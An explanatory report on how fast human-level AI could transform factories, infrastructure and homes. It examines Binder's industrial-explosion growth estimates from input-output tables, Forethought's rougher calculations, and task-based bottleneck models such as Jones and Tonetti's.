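# Whether human-level AI, without superintelligence, could quickly transform factories, infrastructure and homes

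## The claim and what it would take to be true

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Predictions of sudden economic change often assume superintelligence and the inventions that might follow from it. But some researchers hold that AI which only matches human workers could remake factories, infrastructure and homes within years, using existing machines and production methods. Others expect this to take decades, because people would still have to build, approve and install the machines and learn to use them.

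Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) makes the clearest case for a fast transformation. Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, imagines an AI that could handle the tasks it is given as competently as a skilled employee. He assumes no other new technology and no recursive self-improvement, in which AI would design ever better AI until it reached superintelligence. Even so, he concludes that machines could take over all physical production, and that its output could double roughly every year.

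Binder starts from the claim that labor limits production now. Firms can buy more machines but can't manufacture workers, so extra factories would stand empty. He then argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Industrial arms have surpassed human arms in precision and force for over half a century, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, but such machines lacked cheap, competent control. If AI supplies it, factories can make robots that serve as workers, and those robots can build more factories and more robots.

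*The AI industrial explosion* (2026), a longer technical version of the argument, concludes from this that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that this is a claim about technology, not economics. This is only partly right, because an economist can accept that an economy would grow very fast once robots staffed the mines, foundries and building sites, and still think that getting there will take thirty years. Binder himself allows several years for the transition, and much of the disagreement is about whether that estimate is right.

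### Two neighbouring claims

Two other ideas often accompany Binder's, and they need different evidence. The first is that AI could raise physical output before capable robots exist, by telling human workers what to do. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes manual workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI watches, advises each of them in real time and uses what it observes to reorganise the whole plant. This requires progress only in AI's cognitive ability, so Forethought expects it to come before robot factories. It puts the possible gain, very roughly, at tenfold. The gain would happen once rather than compound, because the number of people is fixed and there is a limit to how efficiently they can work.

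The other idea is that superintelligence would bring physical technology that nobody can build today. Forethought's example is nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that could assemble almost any structure and copy themselves far faster than a factory can. Binder rules this out by assuming that technology stays fixed. He does not expect that to hold for long, since within a few doublings of output AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would invent things of their own. He makes the assumption to show how much would follow without any new inventions. His argument therefore depends on how quickly ordinary robots could spread, whether or not nanotechnology is possible.

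### A yardstick for "transform"

In this report, a sector counts as transformed if, within ten years of the arrival of human-level AI, its physical output doubles or most of the equipment in use is newly automated or replaced by equipment of a different kind. Replacing a worn press with an identical one does not count.

A washing machine factory would pass the test if it made twice as many machines a year, or if robots took over most of the stations where people now fit hoses and drums. A power grid would pass if it delivered twice as much electricity, or if its operators replaced or automated most of its lines, transformers and substations. A home would pass if machines that work unattended replaced most of its equipment for heating, cooking and cleaning. The test applies to each sector as a whole, so one highly automated plant or one wealthy household with a robot servant would not be enough.

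A quantity growing continuously at a rate *g* per year has a doubling time of 0.69/*g* years, so doubling within a decade takes growth of about 7% a year. That is far below Binder's figure for a fully automated economy but far above the present rate. He says physical output now doubles every few decades.

The half of the test that concerns equipment depends on the capital stock, meaning all the machines, buildings and structures in use at one time. *The AI industrial explosion* puts the stock on which private industry in the United States relies, including public roads and water systems, at about $34 trillion. By its figures, equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year, structures 2 to 4%, and the capital of utilities, most of it in power plants and transmission lines, around 3%. At those rates, today's equipment would lose between two-thirds and nine-tenths of its value over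 ten years, but a utility's capital would lose only about a quarter. Part of this loss is obsolescence, so many machines stay in service longer than the rates suggest. A factory owner who wants to automate can thus do much of it when old machines are due for replacement anyway, whereas a grid operator would have to scrap sound equipment or build a great deal beside it.

### Five steps that must all go fast

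Between a capable AI and a changed factory, grid or kitchen lie five pieces of work:

- designing the change: the new layout, process or product;
- controlling machines well enough to carry it out;
- making those machines in sufficient number;
- getting permission and installing them;
- people taking them up, as managers, workers, customers or householders.

Human-level AI speeds up design almost by definition, since design is cognitive work, but the other four depend on other things. Control needs experience of the physical world. Forethought points out that data about that world are expensive to gather, while documents and screen recordings are plentiful. Robots still struggle in unstructured environments, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), although self-driving vehicles are a notable exception. Making machines needs metal, machine tools and know-how that may not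 be written down anywhere. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, gives the example of the German firm Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines depend on many small techniques spread among its employees, so no single person could explain the whole process. Smith thinks AI might learn such techniques quickly if firms recorded their workers closely enough. Permission depends on officials and neighbours, and uptake depends on money, trust and habit.

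Suppose that converting a plant takes 30 months: six for the design, twelve waiting for machines, six for permits and installation, and six more until the staff run the new line well. An AI that finishes the design in an afternoon cuts the project to about 24 months, a saving of one-fifth. Designing the plant even faster would save less than a day. Installation also has to be repeated in a way that design does not. An engineer or an AI has to design a kitchen robot only once, and copying the design costs nothing, but somebody has to pay for, deliver and fit a robot in every home. Forethought makes the same point about AI and robots generally: a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to reach its first million.

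Today's robots can do far more work than they are used for. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but they are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Binder would reject this extrapolation, with some reason. Robots are expensive partly because firms build so few of them, and he expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars once manufacturers build as many of them as cars. Anthropic's figure describes a world without human-level AI, but it does show that it may be a long time before anyone buys a machine that can do a job.

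This last stretch, in which a working technology spreads among those who could use it, is usually called diffusion. Binder thinks it a minor matter. He expects AI workers to spread the way skilled labourers enter an economy, not the way cars or trains did, because an employer who takes on a competent engineer does not first have to learn engineering. He also calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is whether the change ever comes, but a few years are a large part of a ten-year period. The comparison with hired labour is also more persuasive for a firm that can take on an AI engineer tomorrow than for a household, which employs no engineers, or a planning office with a queue of applications.

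Binder treats regulation similarly. He concedes that it will slow deployment, but argues that the build-out would shift to whichever state or country allows it, because the profits would be enormous. If he is right, an industrial boom would happen somewhere, but the grid in a country that blocked the build-out would stay as it was, at least until competition pushed that country to allow it. The argument supports the claim about homes even less directly, since the fastest-growing economy in his calculation makes machinery, materials and energy, and few consumer goods. He does expect robots to build houses, cook and clean as well, but he has to argue for that separately, because a transformed steel industry would not prove it.

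### Has human-level AI already arrived?

Binder treats human-level AI as something still to come. He writes that current systems are "not close to AGI" and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed. Smith takes the opposite view in a mid-2026 post, writing that AGI, or whatever one wants to call it, "is certainly here", and yet "the world remains much the same". He notes that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, a mathematical problem that had stood for 87 years, while long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer to Smith's view in September 2026, when he launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) answered that the public evidence did not yet show AI to be superior at most economically valuable work.

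If Smith is right that human-level AI already exists, each month without much change in factories and homes is weak evidence against the claim that such AI transforms them quickly. If Binder is right that it doesn't exist yet, the lack of change is to be expected.

Measurements from 2026 favour Binder, though by a shrinking margin. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. AI systems do less well at paid work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to animation, which took people 29 hours each on average. Human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the figure was 15.8%, according to the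 Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reports in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. The index leaves out manual work, conversations with the client and assignments that run for months.

Office work looks similar. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models their research institute's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would mark a colleague's. The two best models scored 65% on average. Models that get two-thirds of the way through most tasks are useful, but somebody else has to finish the work.

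The AI companies' own data are harder to interpret. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that OpenAI says its agents can complete clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Naam's critique of November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal figures released by OpenAI and Google and finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Both accounts can be true, since an agent may complete some long, clearly specified tasks and still fail too often on short, messy ones to be left unsupervised. An employer who hands over a job needs an agent reliable enough to work without supervision.

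Smith and Binder are applying different tests. Smith asks whether AI is smarter than people at the problems it is given, and he has a strong case that it is. Binder asks whether it can do a person's job at a competitive price. In an earlier essay for Asia Times, Smith called today's AI superintelligent but listed permanent autonomy, long-term memory and highly capable robots among the things it would still need to take control of the planet. Most jobs require the first two, and fully automating physical jobs requires the third. Human-level AI, as the industrial claim needs to define it, had therefore not arrived by November 2026, so the unchanged look of factories and homes is little evidence of what would happen if it did.

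Even on Smith's reading, the quiet so far is weaker evidence than it seems. AI systems of the strength he describes have existed for months, and most factories take one to two years to build. A calm 2026 rules out a transformation that takes months, which Binder never predicted, but it is consistent with one that takes five years or fifty. Even the people most confident about AI don't expect instant uptake in work that needs no robots or building permits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2026 that AI able to do most or all jobs would probably exist in much less than five years. In remarks collected by Lockwood, he allowed another one to five years for it to spread through white-collar work.

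## How fast an automated economy could grow, calculated from production data

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The estimate is based on how long the economy's factories, mines and power plants would take to produce another full set, because growth depends on this. Government statistics contain most of the data needed to calculate that time.

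### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry in a country buys from every other industry. One entry gives the electricity that smelters buy for each dollar of aluminium they sell, and another gives the aluminium that goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners took up the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

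The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

A simple example is an invented economy that makes only machines and materials and needs no human workers. Each machine in a materials mill produces 10 tonnes of material a year. Each machine in the machine factory uses 10 tonnes of material a year to build one new machine. One machine in ten wears out each year.

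Suppose there are 100 machines, 50 in the mills and 50 in the factory. The mills produce 500 tonnes a year, just enough for the factory to make 50 machines. Ten of those replace worn-out machines and the other 40 add to the stock. If the new machines go to work at once, half in the mills and half in the factory, the stock grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. It doubles in about 1.7 years (0.69/0.4).

Any split of the machines other than an even one gives slower growth. With 80 machines in the mills and 20 in the factory, the mills would produce 800 tonnes, but the factory could use only 200 and would make 20 machines. Ten of those would be replacements, so the stock of machines would grow by 10% while unused material piled up. The von Neumann rate of this economy is therefore 0.4 a year.

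With hundreds of industries the same bookkeeping takes the form

**x** = **Ax** + **Dx** + *g***Bx**

Here **x** lists the yearly output of every sector, and *g* is the growth rate. **A** gives the goods each sector uses up per unit of output, **D** the goods it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and **B** the stock of equipment and buildings it must have in place. The equation means that output has to cover intermediate inputs, replacement and new capital. For machines in the small economy, this is 50 = 0 + 10 + 0.4 × 100, and for materials, 500 = 500 + 0 + 0. Household consumption and exports would add two more terms, but both are set to zero in calculating the von Neumann rate. The Perron-Frobenius theorem, which applies to matrices of this kind, implies that there is one highest growth rate and one mix of industries that can sustain it.

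### The calculation for the United States

*The AI industrial explosion* solves this equation for 398 sectors of the American economy, using 2017 tables. If workers cost nothing and plants ran as much as they do now, output would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years.

Many plants run only one shift, five days a week, but robots could work nights and weekends. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, with staff on site around the clock but normal stops for maintenance. At that level of use, the growth rate would be 0.85 a year. If plants never stopped, it would be 1.38. Binder expects a robot economy's growth rate to fall between these two figures.

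The result also holds outside the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 sectors. He set aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because of faults in their data. The other rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. He left out China because he found no reliable figures for it.

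The table below starts from free labour and adds other costs one at a time, so each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Costs included | Growth per year, current plant use | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year, emergency plant use | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
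| Construction lags | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Robots and computing cost little compared with the value of the work they would do. Binder supposes a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 to build and replaces a person paid $30 an hour. If it worked nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year, it would do about $260,000 worth of work and pay for itself in about six weeks. The $30,000 is a guess at the cost under mass production. Binder puts the cost of today's humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and at $200,000 the payback time would be about nine months. The calculation also uses today's wage, which would fall once robots were plentiful.

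The growth calculation treats the same robot as one more kind of equipment that the economy has to build, with each robot doing the work of about four full-time employees. Replacing any worker with AI, manual or not, also requires a share of a data centre. Binder uses a middle estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. On that estimate, one server replaces about 130 people and costs $425,000, including its building and power supply.

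That estimate is very uncertain, since the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, and plants are used as much as they are now, the growth rate falls from 0.56 to 0.33 a year and the economy takes 2.1 years to double. That cut of two-fifths seems significant, although Binder writes in his later article that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly". An economy that doubled every two years would still grow far faster than any does now.

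**Minerals and fuels.** Miners use up the best deposits first, so each further tonne of metal takes more equipment. Copper is the most important case among the bulk metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take roughly another 800 million tonnes. The average ore grade has already fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that the doubling would push miners down to 0.37% ore and require 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne as today, rising to 3.3 times in an economy ten times the present size.

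At that point the ore would be close to a natural barrier at about 0.1% copper, below which the copper atoms sit inside ordinary silicate rock and take perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to free. But aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Iron, which matters most to an economy building machinery, is far more abundant than copper. Binder calculates that poorer metal ores would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year.

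Oil is a more serious problem. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and present technology could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times the present size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than is recoverable. Natural gas could support growth to about eight or ten times the present size, and coal could support more, but burning so much of either would greatly damage the climate.

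Binder doubles the equipment needed for mining and fuel extraction to account for both poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. This adjustment looks too small if the economy gives up fossil fuels altogether. His separate calculation for an all-electric economy, which assumes emergency plant use and projected 2030 costs, gives growth of 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, compared with 0.70 in the table. He has also conceded, in reply to a reader, that four hours of storage isn't enough to make solar power reliable. Starting from these lower growth rates, lags and consumption like those in the table's last two rows would stretch the doubling time to between three and four years.

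**Construction lags.** A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery but produces nothing. In the small economy of mills and machines, a six-month wait before each new machine starts work would cut growth from 0.40 to about 0.33 a year. For the American economy, Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. A six-month average corresponds to a project that takes a year, because builders add materials gradually and the average wait is therefore about half the construction time.

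Slower building would reduce growth less than one might expect. If the average wait for structures were two years, which implies four-year projects, growth at emergency plant use would still be nearly 0.5 a year, before accounting for the extra mining and energy required.

**Consumption.** The rates in the first four rows are for an economy that reinvests everything it makes. For the last row, Binder uses the Ramsey model, a standard model of saving. Growth in this model is (*r* − *ρ*)/*η*, where *r* is the growth rate with everything reinvested, *ρ* is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. The last row fits *ρ* = 0.1 and *η* = 1.5, since (0.45 − 0.1)/1.5 ≈ 0.23.

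That amounts to reinvesting about half of net output, which is what remains after replacing worn-out equipment. According to Binder, Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment only replaces old equipment. If a robot economy reinvested one-fifth of its net output, it would grow about 9% a year and take nearly eight years to double. Binder thinks competition would prevent such low reinvestment, because a country or company that saved less than its rivals would soon fall behind. His argument is plausible for states that fear each other, but it is a political claim that production data can't confirm.

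### Getting from today's economy to that one

The rates above apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's US economy does not. On the fastest path, machinery would make up about 17% of output, up from 1% now. Construction would rise from about 5% to 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. The United States, like the small economy with 80 of its 100 machines in the mills, produces many things that do little to help it make more machines.

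In a simple model of how long the change might take, a separate group of automated factories starts from nothing. Each year investors put a share *s* of the present economy's output into it, and it also grows by itself at a rate *g*. If it needs *k* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, its output matches the old economy's after (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) years. Because of the logarithm, this time is not very sensitive to how much investors put in. Binder finds that total output would double in about five years if they put in 13% of GDP, which is roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years with only 0.1%.

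For a more realistic estimate, Binder modelled the transition across 71 industries. In the model, a planner chooses which industries to expand each year, while people keep consuming what they consume today. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors, with output doubling in 4.3 years at current plant use, or 2.4 years if plants run around the clock. Making labour free would shorten the doubling time at current plant use only slightly, from 4.3 years to 4.1.

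Energy production grows slowly partly because it is already a big industry. A planner can double a small machine-tool industry by diverting a little steel and a few factories to it, but doubling the power supply takes a large share of everything the economy can build. Power plants also need a lot of equipment relative to the electricity they sell. Every other industry uses energy, so none can grow much faster than the energy supply for long. Binder therefore treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the physical economy's size.

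Part four of *The AI industrial explosion* compares sectors by payback time, the time a sector's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything its suppliers use up. With present methods and equipment running around the clock, payback time is about 19 days for machine shops, 30 days for power generation and 41 days for oil and gas extraction. If solar panels supplied all the power, payback time for power generation would rise to 1.6 years. The economy could then grow at no more than 0.64 a year even if everything else were free, and the full calculation gives 0.48 a year.

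These transition times still assume that equipment starts working as soon as it is made. An average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years before it starts working lengthens the first doubling of utilities from 2.4 years to about 4. With the lags and saving rates that Binder considers most plausible, the first doubling takes roughly 4 to 5 years. It takes just under 7 if the average lag is a year and the economy invests no more than 30% of its output. Growth then speeds up as industries that make machines become a larger share of the economy. With a half-year lag and half of output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

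All the estimates that combine lags with saving assume that plants run day and night from the start. If plants ran only as much as they do now, the first doubling would take more than four years even without lags. The electricity supply would still double well within ten years of human-level AI arriving, if the building boom began soon afterward. Homes might change very little in that time, because households get nothing extra in the basic version of the model while the factories multiply.

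### Changing the methods of production

A robot economy would have little reason to keep making things exactly as American firms did in 2017, so Binder's next estimate lets production methods change, but only to ones that exist now or that American industry once used. He concludes that the maximum growth rate is between 1 and 2 a year, at which the economy would double every four to eight months.

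The change he trusts most is to remove whatever firms buy only because they employ people: offices, payroll systems, drivers' cabs, workers' lunches. With shortened construction times, this change alone brings growth to 0.88 a year. He then adds three more. AI managers bring average plants closer to the standard of the best ones. Firms build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense when the economy doubles every year. They also use more robots with simpler machinery, because labour has become cheap. With all four changes, growth is 1.28 a year.

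Binder also considers older production methods. A steel mill in 1947 used many more workers but less equipment per tonne of steel than a modern one. Over the next seven decades, American firms kept replacing workers with machinery, and he calculates that this more than halved the country's von Neumann growth rate. If robots made workers cheap, some of the old methods would be worth using again. When he allows them only for the goods that are easiest to compare across the decades, and leaves out offices and canteens as before, the growth rate is 1.12 a year.

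Some of the assumptions are easy to accept, such as that an unstaffed factory needs no car park, but the higher figures depend on more doubtful ones. Binder assumes that AI eliminates all the time that projects now spend on regulation, and that builders everywhere match the fastest construction times on record. Anthropic's AI model Claude supplied the most optimistic estimates of the savings from making equipment less durable, and no measurements support them. None of the figures allows for consumption, and Binder has not recalculated the effect of scarcer minerals and fuels for the new methods.

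### Two rougher estimates

The research note from Forethought, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also estimates a doubling time of about a year, using two much shorter calculations. One compares what American factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. A factory worth $1 billion that produced $1 billion of new equipment a year could copy itself in a year, and one that produced half as much would need two. For 2022 the note gives $2.6bn of manufacturing value added and $5.4bn of physical capital, which implies a doubling time of about two years.

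Both amounts must be in trillions, not billions. *The AI industrial explosion*, using data from the same agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. Manufacturing capital of $5.4 trillion would be a fifth of that, whereas $5.4 billion would be only 0.02 per cent. The error does not affect the ratio between the two amounts. The note's formulas for doubling time also wrongly divide yearly output by capital, but its worked examples correctly divide capital by yearly output.

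Davidson and Hadshar shorten the two years to one or less because they think very capable AI management could raise productivity two to four times. That adjustment is a guess, and the ratio itself leaves out the mines, power plants and roads that factories depend on and doesn't account for wear. Binder's tables cover both, so they are a better guide.

The other calculation starts from what a robot could earn. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought multiplies this by three because a robot can work day and night, and by two because AI would direct it as well as the best workers direct themselves. The resulting $240,000 a year would pay for a $100,000 robot in five months.

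But a robot's earnings can buy a second robot only if there is a factory to build it in. The price of a robot today covers only part of the cost of a factory that may last ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the robots would have to build new factories far sooner than that, and the cost of each robot would rise steeply. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, then shorten it back to about one year by assuming that AI also does the design and management that people are now paid for. They put less weight on this method than on comparing output with capital.

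The agreement with Binder's figure is weaker support than it looks because the two estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of output with capital. The robot calculation is more independent, but it gives a year only after several large adjustments in opposite directions.

### How far to trust the method

These calculations all estimate how fast an economy could physically grow if machines could do every job and investors put the output back into the right industries. They don't estimate how likely such growth is or when it would happen. One reader made much the same point when sharing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, saying that Binder's work establishes that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

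Even as a calculation of what is possible, Binder's estimate applies the tables well outside the conditions they describe. Leontief's success with steel is a good reason to take input-output analysis seriously, but he was forecasting five years ahead in an economy whose industries kept roughly their usual proportions. Binder's calculation requires machinery to grow to sixteen times its present share of output. The tables give the average cost of making machinery at today's scale, and the equation assumes that doubling the inputs always doubles the output. His estimate may be too low, because manufacturing usually gets cheaper at larger volumes, as he points out, or too high wherever one supplier or one scarce skill limits how fast an industry can expand.

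Binder's calculation probably understates how much equipment it takes to make leading-edge computer chips. The input-output table has 398 sectors, but the equipment data cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each sector the average for its broad industry. The calculation therefore assumes that the most advanced chip plant needs no more equipment per dollar of output than electronics manufacturing in general.

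A reader of the series thought an industrial explosion was likely but suggested that doubling the output of such chips every year might be the main obstacle to fast growth. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of capital to hold back an economy already built for growth, which could offset long delivery times with a larger chip industry. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a shortage could be hidden within a larger sector. He also assumed that AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, he wrote, the cost could slow growth considerably, though he doubted that this would last.

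His reply works better for an economy that has had years to adjust than for the first doubling. A missing part can stop a robot from working even if it makes up a tiny share of the robot's cost. In the equation this never happens, because every industry can expand as long as it receives its inputs. Binder concedes something similar in the fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion*, which covers whether better technology could let an economy double within weeks. He finds it plausible that robots and chips would limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are long and hard to analyse.

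The calculations also simplify trade. The basic one treats the United States as a closed economy that makes everything it uses, and the transition model holds net exports constant while domestic factories supply all the growth. These assumptions are reasonable for the world as a whole, but a single country might grow faster by importing machine tools, or more slowly if it relied on a foreign supplier that couldn't expand.

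Unlike any real investor, the planner in the transition model also knows what every industry will need for years ahead and never builds the wrong plant. It can put machinery and metals first because it knows demand for them will follow. Binder expects a real boom to begin with investors bidding against each other for machines and construction workers, and rising prices bringing idle factories back into use. Some investors would guess wrong, and others would wait to see whether the boom lasted before paying for a new foundry. The planner's four to five years is therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

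The method's biggest assumption is full automation from the start, at least in mining, manufacturing, construction and utilities, the only industries that matter much to the growth rate. Binder's answer is that if some tasks there still needed people, those who had lost their jobs could do them. His model starts with almost no robots and reaches about 20 million by the fourth year, which is broadly in line with a forecast by the research group Epoch AI. But it assumes that each robot can do the work as soon as it is built.

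Binder accepts that growth in the early years could be slower than his model implies, because investors may take time to redirect their money and automated construction will at first still be improving with experience. He thinks it could also be faster, because by the time AI can do every job, firms may already have spent years building robots and expanding the industries that make machinery.

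## Growth models in which some tasks hold back the rest

Binder's growth rates assume full automation. Many economists who study AI assume instead that machines take over most of the work and people still have to do the rest. The remaining human work then limits how far total output can grow. Their forecasts are mostly far below Binder's, and much of the gap depends on how many tasks people must still do and whether workers who lose other jobs can help with them.

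### The task model

In a task model, a firm or a whole economy produces output by carrying out a set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do. A bottleneck task, or weak link, is one that stays slow or scarce and so limits total output, however fast the others become. The strength of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and if one task is limited, total output stays finite even with an unlimited amount of the others.

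The standard formula is

*Y* = (Σ *aᵢ* *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *Y* is total output, *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* and *aᵢ* is that task's weight.

Suppose a furniture firm has 50 designers and 50 assemblers, and each completes one unit of work a year. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(0.5/*Y₁* + 0.5/*Y₂*), so output is 50. If AI makes design unlimited, the design term falls to zero and output doubles to 1/(0.5/50) = 100. The same 50 assemblers produce more because extra design partly makes up for scarce assembly, for instance through chairs that need fewer screws. If the 50 designers then become assemblers too, output reaches 200, four times the original level.

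With fixed proportions (σ = 0), each chair needs a set amount of design and a set amount of assembly. Unlimited design then raises output only if the designers move to assembly, and output doubles if they all do.

| Elasticity | Output if workers stay (start = 1) | Output if all move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In each row, moving the workers doubles output, because twice as many people then do the remaining task. If machines take over a share *s* of the tasks and the workers don't move, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). Moving the displaced workers to the remaining tasks multiplies output by a further 1/(1−*s*), whatever the elasticity.

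### Cost disease

The economist William Baumol made an older version of this argument in the 1960s, when he noted that a sector which doesn't improve can hold back the others. As other goods get cheaper, the stagnant sector's output becomes relatively expensive and takes a growing share of spending, which economists call cost disease. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates this with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but construction no faster, the economy may only double, because a think-piece is a poor substitute for a building.

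The formula gives that result with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who stay in their current jobs. If writers could become builders, the economy would grow 3.3-fold, and about nine in ten workers would be builders.

The Gradient gives examples from the American economy, where televisions and food became cheap while healthcare and education, which depend on people's time, became expensive and slowed growth. Binder accepts that this will continue and expects human services to become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, but he replies that expensive babysitting doesn't stop factories from multiplying. He is right about physical output. GDP weights each product by its price, so cost disease can keep GDP growth low while the tonnage of steel and the number of machines grow quickly.

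The objection is stronger when the slow work is physical. The Gradient essay lists housing, energy and transport among the present bottlenecks, and construction productivity has been falling. If construction stays slow, new factories and power stations will be slow to build too. According to the essay, growth is highly unlikely to accelerate greatly without progress in manipulating the physical world. Binder would agree, since his argument depends on robots.

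### Jones and Tonetti on past and future automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on bottlenecks. It first estimates how much automation contributed to past American growth in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't account for. In American private business, it averaged 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023.

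Researchers used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more tasks that each sector has always needed, and to estimate how far machines did each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

In the model, automating a task brings no gain at first, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines keep improving at the task. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. They also calculate that if machines had improved just as fast but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared, because the tasks left to people would have held back output.

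This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It uses an elasticity of 0.3, and lowering that to 0.1 reduces the loss to 57%. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' advantage shrinks to 0.1 points a year and the method no longer gives a meaningful figure for lost growth. The estimate also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

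The low elasticity has better support. A review of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. They also note that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought enough more of it to raise its share.

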